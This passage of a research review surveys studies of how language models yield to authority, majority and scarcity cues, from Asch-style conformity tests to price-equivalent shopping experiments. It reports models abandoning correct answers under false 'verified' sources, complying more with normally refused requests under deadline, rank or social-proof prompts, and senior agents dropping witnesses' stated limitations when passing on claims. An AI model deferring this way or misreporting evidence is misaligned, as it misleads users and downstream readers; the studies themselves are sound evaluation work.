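In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction mainly affected compliance with the cue that Kumar and Chopra had used to fit it. In OLMo-3.1, removing the user direction did not affect compliance with sources, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did. Removing the assistant persona direction changed little in these three models. In OLMo-2, it reduced compliance with sources as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra excluded that model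 from their causal claim. Gemma-4 readily followed false sources, but no direction they fitted reliably controlled its answers. The evidence for separate processes therefore comes from three of the five models.

The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine between 0.90 and 0.995 (1 would mean that they coincide). At 0.995, the value for GPT-OSS, removing the user direction leaves only about a tenth of the source direction's length. Yet removing the user direction lowered GPT-OSS's compliance with sources by 9 points, while removing the source direction lowered it by 78. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder represents who endorsed it. They present this as an interpretation because they haven't tested the two parts separately.

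In a further experiment that supports their view, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for source and user cues, removed what the two cues share, and shifted the model's activations along the direction that remained. Shifting a source prompt towards the user side closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between the two kinds of prompt, and shifting a user prompt towards the source side made the model more compliant. If this holds up, training a model to resist users' false claims won't necessarily protect it from false claims in documents.

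### Levels of expertise

A model that deferred more to people with more expertise would be closer to how people treat authority than one that responded to the word "verified". In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 open models on exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying that a person endorsed a particular answer, such as B. In the medical questions this person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and the endorsed answer was right in some prompts and wrong in others.

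Mammen and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on a set of medical exam questions called MedQA. The model scored 54% without any endorsement. The table gives the change in its score in percentage points.

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −13 | −2 |
| Third-year medical student | −5 | −3 |
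| Chief medical resident | +12 | −9 |
| Board-certified physician | +38 | −36 |

The model followed endorsements more as the endorser's seniority rose, and most of the increase came when the endorser was a physician. But when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, the model's score fell by 13 points, and three other models also lost accuracy. The models may have learned that an answer attributed to a beginner is likely to be wrong.

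When the physician endorsed wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1 also became more confident. Mammen and colleagues found that the model spread its probabilities less evenly over the options even as its accuracy fell sharply. Anyone relying on low confidence to flag errors would have been misled.

They conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their method only weakly supports this. They read the probabilities of the option letters directly, apparently without letting the models write out their reasoning first. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 26% on MedQA this way, about what guessing would give, and its score rose by 22 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The baseline probably reflects the format more than the model's medical knowledge. The 2026 Wharton study is better evidence because its models reasoned before answering.

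Mammen and colleagues also wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without attaching titles, and derived a direction from the difference in the models' activations. When they subtracted this direction, the models recovered much of the accuracy they had lost when the physician endorsed wrong answers. This suggests that the models represent an expert's title and an expert's prose in partly the same way. If so, technical, assured writing might act as an authority cue even without a credential, though Mammen and colleagues didn't test this directly.

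### Rank between agents

A superior can expect obedience without knowing more than a subordinate, so rank has to be tested separately from expertise. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (ACL 2026), Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi had six models act out conversations between people of unequal rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. Human judges agreed that one person outranked the other in 96.5% of the pairs they saw.

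In one experiment, either the higher- or the lower-ranked speaker tried to change the other's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded. In another, one speaker asked the other to do something a model should refuse, sometimes as mild as telling a dirty joke, and GPT-5 judged whether the other speaker complied.

Superiors were slightly more persuasive than subordinates in both experiments and with all six models. They persuaded subordinates 2 to 6 percentage points more often than subordinates persuaded them. Models complied with unsafe requests 2 to 4 points more often when a superior asked. GPT-5, for example, complied 7.4% of the time when a superior asked and 5.2% when a subordinate did.

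These lifts look much smaller than those in the Wharton studies, partly because the models refused nearly everything. Calculated from the reported rates, the odds ratios for a boss's authority on the unsafe requests range from 1.3 to 1.7, which is similar to the 1.6 for a famous scientist's authority in the 2026 Wharton study.

The design leaves it unclear why superiors did better. A high-ranked speaker always faced a low-ranked one, so the superior's authority may have mattered, or a model playing a junior employee may be more obliging to everyone. Conversations between equals would help distinguish these explanations. Models may also argue harder when they play the boss, and *Belief in Authority* (2026) provides some support for this. In its 12-turn conversations between agents run by GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, agents in authoritative roles had influence mainly because they kept to their positions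 while ordinary agents were flexible. Roles based on expertise or admiration had more influence than roles based on formal rank.

Vijjini and colleagues report that larger models are less sensitive to rank. Their evidence is convincing for persuasion, where the gap was 6.1 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 1.6 in the larger. It is weaker for unsafe requests, because they give two different rates for the larger Llama model, and one of them makes its gap no smaller than the smaller model's. They also argue that the effects come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, because a later round of training on people's preferences made little difference. But both versions they compared had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

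Describing the bias in the prompt and telling the model to avoid it reduced GPT-5's unsafe compliance to 0.3% or less. Persuasion also fell below 2%, whoever was speaking. The instruction seems to have stopped GPT-5 from changing its position at all, which makes it a poor remedy for excessive deference to authority. The smaller open models barely changed.

Manjunath told the psychology news site PsyPost that an assistant deployed as a nurse, a paralegal or a junior analyst inherits a social position and its pressures. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) tested eight models in senior roles that had to weigh, check or pass on material from subordinates. The models adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings, but when passing on witness statements, they left out the witnesses' stated limitations in up to 65% of the claims they cited. Kumar and Chopra's hedged notes changed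 far fewer answers than their verified ones, so a senior agent that drops the hedges could make a weak claim persuasive to the next model that reads it.

### When deference is a mistake

A model that gives up a correct answer hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Suppose that it is 90% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and that a source which is right 99% of the time gives the other answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that the source is right is

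(0.99 × 0.10) ÷ (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 92%

The model should switch, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer. In general, with two options, it should switch whenever the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

If a wrong endorsement lowers a model's accuracy by L points and a right one raises it by G, following the endorser improves accuracy overall when the endorser is right more than L ÷ (L + G) of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 with a physician as the endorser, L is 36 and G is 38, so the physician needs to be right only about 49% of the time, which any competent physician would manage. On these figures, deferring is a good policy for this model, even though Mammen and colleagues present it as a vulnerability.

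The threshold is much higher for a model that already answers most questions correctly, because it has little room to improve. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 8% of Kumar and Chopra's questions without a note and 49% with one. A correct source could therefore raise its accuracy by 8 points at most, while a wrong one lowered it by 41 or 42. To help on balance, the source would have to be right at least 84% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 89% for Grok-4.20. A properly verified source would probably meet that threshold on trivia, but anyone can type the word "verified", and the prompts include no information about who checked the answer or how.

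A sensible reader would also use the claim to judge the source. OLMo-3.1 correctly answered that humans have 24 ribs, then changed its answer to 22 when a source labeled as verified endorsed that number. Someone certain about the ribs would conclude that the source was unreliable despite its label. Deferring to a false claim is hardest to defend when the model knows the correct answer well. Kumar and Chopra don't break down the changed answers by the model's initial confidence, so their results can't show how often a model abandoned a correct answer it was confident in.

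Deference, then, counts as an error only if it persists when the authority is doubtful or irrelevant. None of these studies tests this fully. Mammen and colleagues always matched the expert to the subject. A prompt that cited a physician on contract law would show whether models follow relevant knowledge or merely an impressive title. The same question arises when an expert endorses a product in a shopping test. None of the studies contradicts the credential within the prompt, so they don't show whether the effect weakens, as it does in people, when an authority's legitimacy is in doubt.

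Kumar and Chopra propose a follow-up that would keep a tool's claim fixed while changing its attribution, and separately vary whether the claim is true. It would also measure whether models still use correct evidence, which their removal experiments leave open. Removing the authority direction caused no detectable loss on general knowledge and mathematics questions, but those questions contained no sources, so a model that ignored every source would have shown no loss either.

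Requests that a model normally refuses need a different standard from factual claims, because a request has no fact for an expert to be right about. A credential can still matter, since a doctor has a better reason than most people to ask about overdoses. Developers therefore need rules for claims that a model can't verify, and how far to trust such a claim depends on the harm if it is false. Rank doesn't justify requests that a model should refuse from anyone, just as a sous chef should refuse some orders even from the head chef.

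## Social proof: reported majorities and the answers of other agents

Social proof depends on how many people do something rather than on who they are. A user can invoke it by telling a model that most people, or most models, do something, and a researcher can invoke it by showing the model several other agents' answers before it gives its own. Models respond to both cues, but the effect ranges from nothing to more than 70 percentage points and depends heavily on whether the model already found the majority's answer plausible.

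### Evidence or fitting in

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group. In informational influence, people treat the answers of others as evidence, as when someone choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants picks the busier one. In normative influence, they go along to be accepted or to avoid conflict, whatever they privately think. An example is ordering a dessert they don't want because everyone else at the table is having one.

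Researchers can separate normative from informational influence in people by letting participants answer anonymously, which removes the fear of standing out but leaves the evidence unchanged. This works less well with a model, which usually answers in a fresh conversation and has no later contact with the group. The group's acceptance has no obvious bearing on its answers, though it may have learned from human writing that people in groups tend to agree. Normative influence in a model can therefore only mean a shift towards the group's answers that their value as evidence doesn't explain.

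If a model treated other agents' answers only as evidence, the amount they should move it could be calculated. On a question with two options, each independent peer who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and each peer is right 60% of the time. One dissenting peer should lower the model's confidence to 86%, five to 54% and ten to 14%. Such a model would therefore yield more often when it was unsure, and when its peers were numerous or reliable. It would discount peers who had copied from one another and ignore labels unrelated to accuracy.

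In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at trials in which a model's private evidence and the public evidence from others cancelled out, so a model that only weighed evidence would favour neither option. In an investment task, the models more often chose the option favoured by their private evidence. In a legal task with more uncertainty, they leaned towards the option favoured by the public evidence, which Zhong and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence of something like normative influence. But a model that overrated other people's judgement would lean the same way.

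Bito and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, also suggest checking whether the two kinds of influence have different internal representations. Kumar and Chopra ran a similar check for sources and users in their removal experiments.

### What the Wharton prompts claimed about others

In the 2025 insult test, the user told GPT-4o mini that either 92% or 8% of other language models had complied with the request. The model gave the insult in 95.8% of conversations with the higher figure and 90.4% with the lower one. Even with the lower figure, it was almost five times as likely to comply as when it received the request alone.

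Something other than the reported majority must explain most of this. The user's statement that the insult is "OK for me" is a less likely cause, because Meincke and colleagues put similar permission in their control prompts for liking and unity, and the model complied with those only 28.3% and 2.1% of the time. The more likely causes are the mention of a study, which gives the insult a harmless purpose, and the claim that any models had complied at all.

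The lidocaine request shows the opposite pattern. Its control prompt produced barely more compliance than the bare question, while the cue raised compliance from 1.0% to 17.5%. The odds ratio was 21, compared with about 2.4 for the insult request.

In Meincke and colleagues' published example, the 2026 cue instead claims only that students commonly look for different ways to approach the question. Both versions of the prompt, with and without the cue, present the question as ordinary university material. Compliance rose from 57% to 76% with the cue.

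In the 2025 prompt, the user described how other models had responded to a request, much as Asch's participants heard answers from the rest of their group. The 2026 prompt makes the question seem normal, but it gives no percentage and doesn't claim that anyone else has answered it. Its control is also much closer to the cue than the 2025 control was, because it already implies that many people study the subject. That may be why the control did better than the bare question. The 19-point lift therefore measures only the effect of adding the remark about students.

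The 2026 cue could also work purely as information. If students commonly study a topic, a question about it is more likely to have an innocent purpose, which is relevant to whether a model should refuse to answer. Dolan describes the social proof cue as a claim that thousands of other users are already doing the restricted thing. Such a claim would be closer to crowd pressure, but neither published example contains one.

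### Asch's experiment with a model as the participant

The group in Asch's line-matching experiment is plainly wrong, which leaves less room for innocent explanations of conformity. Two of his variations matter most for the comparison with models. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), conformity reached its full strength with only three opponents, and it fell from about 32% of trials to 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer.

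Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used nine multiple-choice tasks, including school science, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn in text characters. Each model first answered alone. If it answered correctly, it received the question again in a new conversation, below the answers of seven "previous participants" who had all chosen the same wrong option. Soffer and colleagues wrote these answers in advance, so each trial involved only one model.

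The models switched to the group's answer in 13.3% of trials, well below the human rate. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, switched 40.8% of the time, and the other 11 averaged about 11%. Random errors can't explain the switching, because the models chose a wrong option that the group had not endorsed in only about 4% of trials.

Each model conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, as informational influence would predict. On the line task, five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, exceeded the human conformity rate of 32%.

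Some of this conformity may be due to guessing, however. The smallest models matched the lines correctly 48% of the time when alone, and guessing among three lines would give 33%. If they either knew the answer or guessed, more than half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Asch's result was striking because people denied what they could see, whereas these models may often have only given up a guess when seven others disagreed.

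Soffer and colleagues then replaced some of the wrong peers with allies who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models of different sizes still chose the wrong answer.

| Wrong peers to allies | Small models (up to 4 billion) | Medium (7 to 14 billion) | Large (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 6 to 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 to 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
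| 4 to 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 to 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A single ally stopped most of Asch's participants from conforming but had almost no effect on these models. The usual explanation for people is that an ally makes dissent feel acceptable, a normative effect. The small and medium models mostly kept the wrong answer until it was nearly outnumbered, as if they were counting votes. The large models gave it up more gradually and much sooner.

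In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) also found that breaking unanimity has mixed effects. They placed a model among six other agents that had a record of right or wrong answers from earlier discussions. In one condition, reducing the number of agents who agreed from six to three lowered Llama3-70B's conformity from 69.9% to 32.6%. In another, a single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity from 30.0% to 39.9%. These rates are hard to compare with those of Soffer and colleagues because the agents had track records, but they are further evidence that one dissenter doesn't reliably protect a model.

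Asking the models to reason before answering cut their average conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the small increase in conformity that an ally had caused in some models.

### Plausible answers and group size

The models in that experiment are small by current standards. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of the newest, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It replaced Asch's lines with ten sentences, each missing a word, such as one about the "_____ destruction of the rainforest".

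They first had each model fill each blank 100 times. Any word that appeared in at least 5% of the replies counted as one of the model's own answers. They also had another model generate words that had never appeared in the replies, at three distances in meaning from the favourite. The test question offered two of these words and two fillers. Each model answered it 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

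With ten participants, the lift was 49 points when the group chose another of the model's own words. It fell to 30 points for an unused word close in meaning to the favourite, 24 for one at a medium distance, and zero for a distant one. All six models showed this pattern, though the lift for their own words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call shifts between words a model already uses "informational" and shifts to words it never used "normative", though they don't claim that models feel social pressure. The "normative" label is hard to justify. A word that never appears in 100 replies may still have a probability of up to about 3%, and a model may accept a word it wouldn't have thought of, as people do when they see a crossword solution. A pull towards the group for its own sake should also have moved at least some answers to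 the distant words. Asch's participants conformed on a third of trials when the group's answer was visibly wrong, but the models showed no comparable conformity.

The sentences also have no single correct answer. When "relentless" and a near-synonym both fit, a model makes no error by taking the group's choice, so a 49-point increase is less alarming than a much smaller one on a factual question.

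The lift grew from 22 points with one participant to its full size with about five, and changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou find this surprising, but it resembles the levelling-off Asch saw after three opponents. It doesn't fit the calculation for independent peers, in which the second five count for as much as the first. The models may treat the answers as if the participants had influenced one another, or they may respond to the presence of a consensus rather than the number of people in it.

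### Majorities of people and majorities of AIs

The 2025 Wharton cue cited other language models, and the 2026 cue cited students. In a June 2026 interview with Dolan, Meincke and Shapiro said this difference matters. They said a model is more likely to do something if the user reports that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs "has no effect". They gave no figures and did not name the models or describe the prompts.

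Their web pages about the two studies contain no such comparison. The nearest published result is the 2025 insult test, in which citing a majority of language models raised compliance by 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. This effect is small but not zero, and compliance was already too high to rise much further. The test was also run on GPT-4o mini, while the remark may refer to newer models. The interview statement therefore still needs to be tested.

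Soffer and colleagues compared human and AI majorities, and their results suggest the opposite. They told each model that it was an AI assistant in a study with both AI and human participants, and labelled its seven wrong peers as either human or AI. In a separate test, they assigned the model to a meaningless "Group Blue" and labelled the peers Blue or Green.

| Label on the seven wrong peers | Conformity, answer only | Conformity with reasoning |
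|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Human participants | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Blue (the model's own group) | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Green (the other group) | 4.2% | 4.8% |

When the models answered without reasoning, labeling peers as AIs raised conformity significantly, while labeling them as humans made no reliable difference. A correct human ally did not reduce conformity. When one human contradicted six AI peers, the models followed the AI peers in 20.0% of trials, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs.

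This doesn't refute Meincke and Shapiro. When models used reasoning, as the 2026 Wharton models did, the gap between the AI and human labels shrank to less than a point, and neither label had a significant effect. The tasks also differ. A survey that recommends an action could show what people find acceptable, and a survey of AIs would be much weaker evidence of that. A school science question has the same right answer whoever responds. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also cite a 2026 paper by Bajaj and Tiganj whose title states that human experts matter more to models than other models do, although this might be because they are experts rather than because they are human.

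The Blue and Green results bear on the older question of whether conformity comes from treating others' answers as evidence or from wanting to fit in. The model reads the same seven wrong letters in both conditions, so copying the most frequent letter can't explain the fourfold difference. The colour also gives no information about accuracy, which makes this the best evidence in these experiments for something other than informational influence. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from texts in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders. They also argue that it isn't sycophancy, because sycophancy wouldn't explain why a model follows Green peers less than unlabelled ones. The pattern is weaker than in people, who show conformity of 58% with their own group and 8% with another in the figures they cite. Most of it also disappears when the models reason.

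### A tendency to agree

Some models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which can look like social influence. Suppose a model expresses no view on whether Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky, then agrees that he is after talking to an agent who is sure of it. The model might have agreed with the statement without hearing the agent's opinion, so its agreement alone doesn't show that the agent persuaded it.

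Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, separate these explanations by also asking about the negated statement, that Bach is not a greater composer. Answers range from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A persuaded model might answer +1 to the original and −1 to the negation, while a model that merely tends to agree might answer +1 to both. As a rough guide, half the difference between the two answers reflects the model's opinion, and half their sum reflects its tendency to agree. These values are 1 and 0 for the persuaded model, and 0 and 1 for the other.

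Negation can't show where an opinion came from, however, because the model may have held it since training, so Brockers and colleagues also varied the starting opinions. They assigned each of two agents one of five opinions on 12 topics, ran 25 discussions for every combination, and measured both agents' opinions after each of five rounds. This design separates a partner's influence, which makes a model's final opinion depend on the partner's starting opinion, from the model's own tendency to reach the same opinion whatever its partner thinks.

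They fitted a statistical model in which the expected change in an agent's opinion x, when its partner holds opinion y, is the sum of four pulls:

expected change = α(y − x) + β₁(±b − x) + β₂(2 − x) + β₃(f − x)

The α term is the partner's influence. The β₁ term is topic bias, a pull towards the model's usual opinion b, which changes sign when the statement is negated. The β₂ term is agreement bias, a pull towards +2 however the statement is worded. The β₃ term applies only to the agent that speaks second and is a pull towards f, the first agent's opening opinion. Each pull fades over the rounds at its own rate. Because the four pulls would shift opinions differently across the wordings and starting points, the strength of each can be estimated from the data.

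Topic bias explained more of the changes in opinion than any other term in all six models Brockers and colleagues tested. The agents usually moved towards the model's default opinion within a round or two, so two agents running on the same model can reach a consensus without persuading each other. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for larger networks. When two agents argued for opposite sides, the others ended up close to the opinion the model gives without any discussion.

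Agreement bias varied much more between models. It was about as strong as topic bias and the partner's influence in Llama-3.1-8B, negative in Qwen2.5-7B, and close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The 2025 Wharton study tested GPT-4o mini, and the model's near-zero bias makes a general habit of agreeing a less likely explanation for that study's results than it would be for results from Llama. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because agreeing with a statement differs from granting a request.

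The partner's influence was relatively strong in GPT-4o mini and Grok, but this was partly because their biases were weak. Both models changed their opinions less than the others did.

Agreement bias can't easily explain the Asch-type results, because a model that chooses between lettered options has no statement to agree with. It is a more plausible explanation when a user says that nine other models believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether they are right, since a model that says yes to most things would appear to follow the majority. To tell the two apart, a tester could ask in every trial whether Sydney is the capital, but have the nine models deny it in half of the trials. A model that follows the majority would change its answer, while one that merely tends to agree would say yes in both cases.

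## Scarcity: time limits and limited stock

Cialdini's scarcity principle concerns the thing on offer, whereas the Wharton studies gave the model a deadline for helping. The deadline raised compliance a great deal in 2025 and slightly in 2026. Other researchers came much closer to Cialdini's principle by telling shopping models that a product was nearly sold out, and most of the models barely responded.

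### The deadline in the Wharton prompts

In the 2025 insult test, the user gave GPT-4o mini either 60 seconds or unlimited time to help, then asked it to call them a jerk. The model complied in 85.1% of conversations with the deadline and 13.2% with unlimited time, a difference of 72 percentage points and an odds ratio of about 38. The request alone succeeded 18.8% of the time, so unlimited time may have lowered compliance slightly, but most of the gap comes from the deadline.

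The lidocaine request is harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini already complied 47.9% of the time in the unlimited-time version, far more often than with the bare question. The deadline added about 28 percentage points. The opening exchange, which both versions share, seems to have raised compliance more than the deadline did. If the model's first reply was an offer to help, commitment explains part of the effect.

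In 2026, Meincke and colleagues presented the time limit as system data instead of as a plea, since newer models tend to resist overt time pressure. Compliance rose from 54% to 63%. The control left this data out, so the 9-point increase includes any effect of having more technical detail in the prompt. A control with data showing that the system was running normally would have isolated the effect of the deadline.

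These two prompts probably don't test scarcity. The principle is that people want to acquire what is scarce, but here the model acquires nothing. The user wants something from the model, and only the time to provide it is short. A model that complied would be responding to urgency, like a locksmith who hurries because a customer has a train to catch.

The best argument for calling this scarcity is that a chance to help is an opportunity that can run out. Post-training rewards a model for being helpful, so a chance that is about to disappear might influence it more than one that will last. Two further prompts could test this. In the scarce version, the user says that this is the only question they will ever ask, but that there is no hurry. In the urgent version, the user needs an answer within a minute but can come back as often as they like. If only the urgent version raised compliance, "urgency"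 would be the better name. Neither Wharton study included such a pair.

Urgency probably doesn't affect a model the way it affects a person. A one-minute deadline leaves a person less time for second thoughts, but a model that reads "60 seconds" can do as much computation as before, unless the text leads it to write a shorter answer or less reasoning. The deadline may instead have worked because, in the training text, people who hear that time is running out often help first and raise objections later. This is plausible, but the studies didn't test it.

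### How to put a price on a cue

Shopping tests use a shortage of goods, as Worchel's experiment with the biscuit jars did. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models recommend one of two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added a sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock," to the end of one product's description.

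The simplest measure is how often the model picks the product with the extra sentence, but it can't show which of two cues is stronger if the model picks the product every time with either one (a ceiling effect). Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the model picked it only half the time. They call the extra price at that point the cue's price-equivalent.

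They measured it as follows:

1. Match two products and add the cue to one of them.
2. Ask the model which product it would recommend to a customer, and allow only "Left" or "Right" as an answer.
3. Repeat the question 24 times. Put the cue on each product equally often, and show the product with the cue first in half of the trials.
4. Raise the price of the product with the cue by 2%, then by 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, and repeat the 24 trials at each price.
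5. Do the same for six pairs of products, and combine the results at each price.
6. Find the two neighbouring prices between which the share of choices falls below half, and draw a straight line between them to estimate where it crosses.

If g is the price premium and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue, then

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

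Suppose two identical pairs of headphones cost $100 each, and one has an expert's recommendation. If only the recommended pair's price rises, a model picks that pair in 70% of trials at $112 and in 40% at $118. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% at $116, so the recommendation has a price-equivalent of 16%. A seller could charge $16 more for the recommended pair, and the model would still pick it as often as the other.

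Step 3 matters because models favour whichever product comes first. GPT-4o, on which Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of cues, chose the first product in 56.3% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%. A model that always picks the first product will pick the one with the cue exactly half the time, which looks like indifference to the cue but isn't evidence of it. The researchers therefore left Llama-3.1-8B out of their comparisons between models.

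### Winning ties without being worth much

The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The shares at equal price are for headphones.

| Sentence added to one product | Picked at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A note that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
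| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." ("coffee experts" for coffee machines) | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

On a $100 pair of headphones, the stock notice is worth $1.60, compared with $19.80 for an expert's recommendation and $21.40 for the strongest best-seller claim. When prices are equal, however, the notice looks almost as powerful as the recommendation.

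The serial number explains why, since GPT-4o nearly always picked the product that mentioned it even though no shopper has a reason to care about it. When two products are otherwise identical, any difference can settle the choice without making the buyer willing to pay more. The stock notice was worth no more than the serial number, so the information about stock seems to have added nothing.

The same explanation doesn't work for the best-seller claims. Buecheler and colleagues ran another test in which the rival product carried a neutral sentence of similar length. The claim of 10,000 customers was still worth 10.6%, so most of its value must come from its content.

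The value of the stock notice depended heavily on position. It was worth 6.1% on the product that came first and 0.9% on the one that came second. For the expert recommendation, the gap was larger in percentage points (25.7% against 13.1%) but much smaller in proportion. The combined figure of 1.6% for the notice is the point where the average of the two curves crosses one half, so it isn't halfway between 6.1% and 0.9%.

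The exact percentages are less reliable than the order of magnitude. The price-equivalent of the strongest best-seller claim ranged from 16.4% to 24.7% depending on how the instruction to the model was phrased. The claim of 10,000 customers was worth 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small to measure properly, and the effect of the stock notice stays below 3% whichever of the six pairs they leave out.

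They caution that the low figure applies to one wording of scarcity. In a smaller experiment on GPT-4o, Buecheler and colleagues tested three other scarcity sentences, along with three for authority and three for social proof. The strongest scarcity sentence was "Almost sold out — only 2 left in stock." For each of the five pairs of headphones tested, the most valuable of the nine sentences was an authority sentence.

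GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models that companies now offer for shopping may behave differently. Buecheler and colleagues tested a smaller set of cues on several other models, including two newer ones from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All the figures in the table are for headphones.

| Model | Picks the low-stock product at equal price | Low stock is worth | Audio experts are worth | Strongest best-seller claim is worth | Picks the dearer of two identical products at +10% |
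|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 1.6% | 19.8% | 21.4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 0 or less | 1.6% | 8.0% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 0 | 14.0% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 1.2% | 1.9% | over 110% | 44% |

Low stock was worth less than 2% on every model, and only 0.3% on Jev, a model that outputs a choice probability instead of text. Claude Sonnet avoided the low-stock product in four out of five trials. It also picked the product with the serial number only 42% of the time, but this effect was much weaker. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet reacted to scarcity in opposite ways, which is a good reason not to generalize about how language models respond to it.

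The last column of the table is needed to compare models, because a price-equivalent depends on two things at once. In a simple version of the model that Buecheler and colleagues use,

price-equivalent = pull of the cue ÷ sensitivity to price

If a cue adds 2 units to a product's appeal and each 1% increase in price removes 0.2 units, the cue offsets a 10% price increase. If each 1% removes only 0.02 units, the same cue offsets a 100% increase. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and about as often when it cost 80% more. The best-seller claim appears to offset a very large price increase for Nova Micro mostly because the model responds so little to price.

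Claude Sonnet picked the product with the expert recommendation in 75% of trials at equal price. But the recommendation is worth only a 1.6% higher price, because the model stops choosing a product as soon as it costs slightly more. A seller could therefore gain very little from the cue by raising the price, which is reassuring for customers.

### Scarcity in other shopping experiments

Three other studies tested scarcity against other cues, in settings that differ more from one another than their results do.

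Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed models a mock online shop page with eight products taken from real Amazon listings. They placed the products and their badges at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. One badge said that between one and five items remained. It had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product. If Gemini would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, adding the badge lowers that to an estimated 7% or so.

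The shop's own "Overall Pick" badge had a far larger effect. It raised a 10% chance of selection to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" badge lowered the chance slightly in all three, to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The models evidently respond differently to a platform's endorsement and a seller's paid placement, although both are short labels next to the product.

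In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested the cue under harder conditions, using an invented skincare brand that competed with a famous one such as CeraVe. At first, with identical specifications, the unknown brand won only about 4% of the time. The table shows how often it won after Chu and Hou added persuasive text to its description and left the famous brand's neutral.

| Text added to the unknown brand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Overall |
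|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof, such as user testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |

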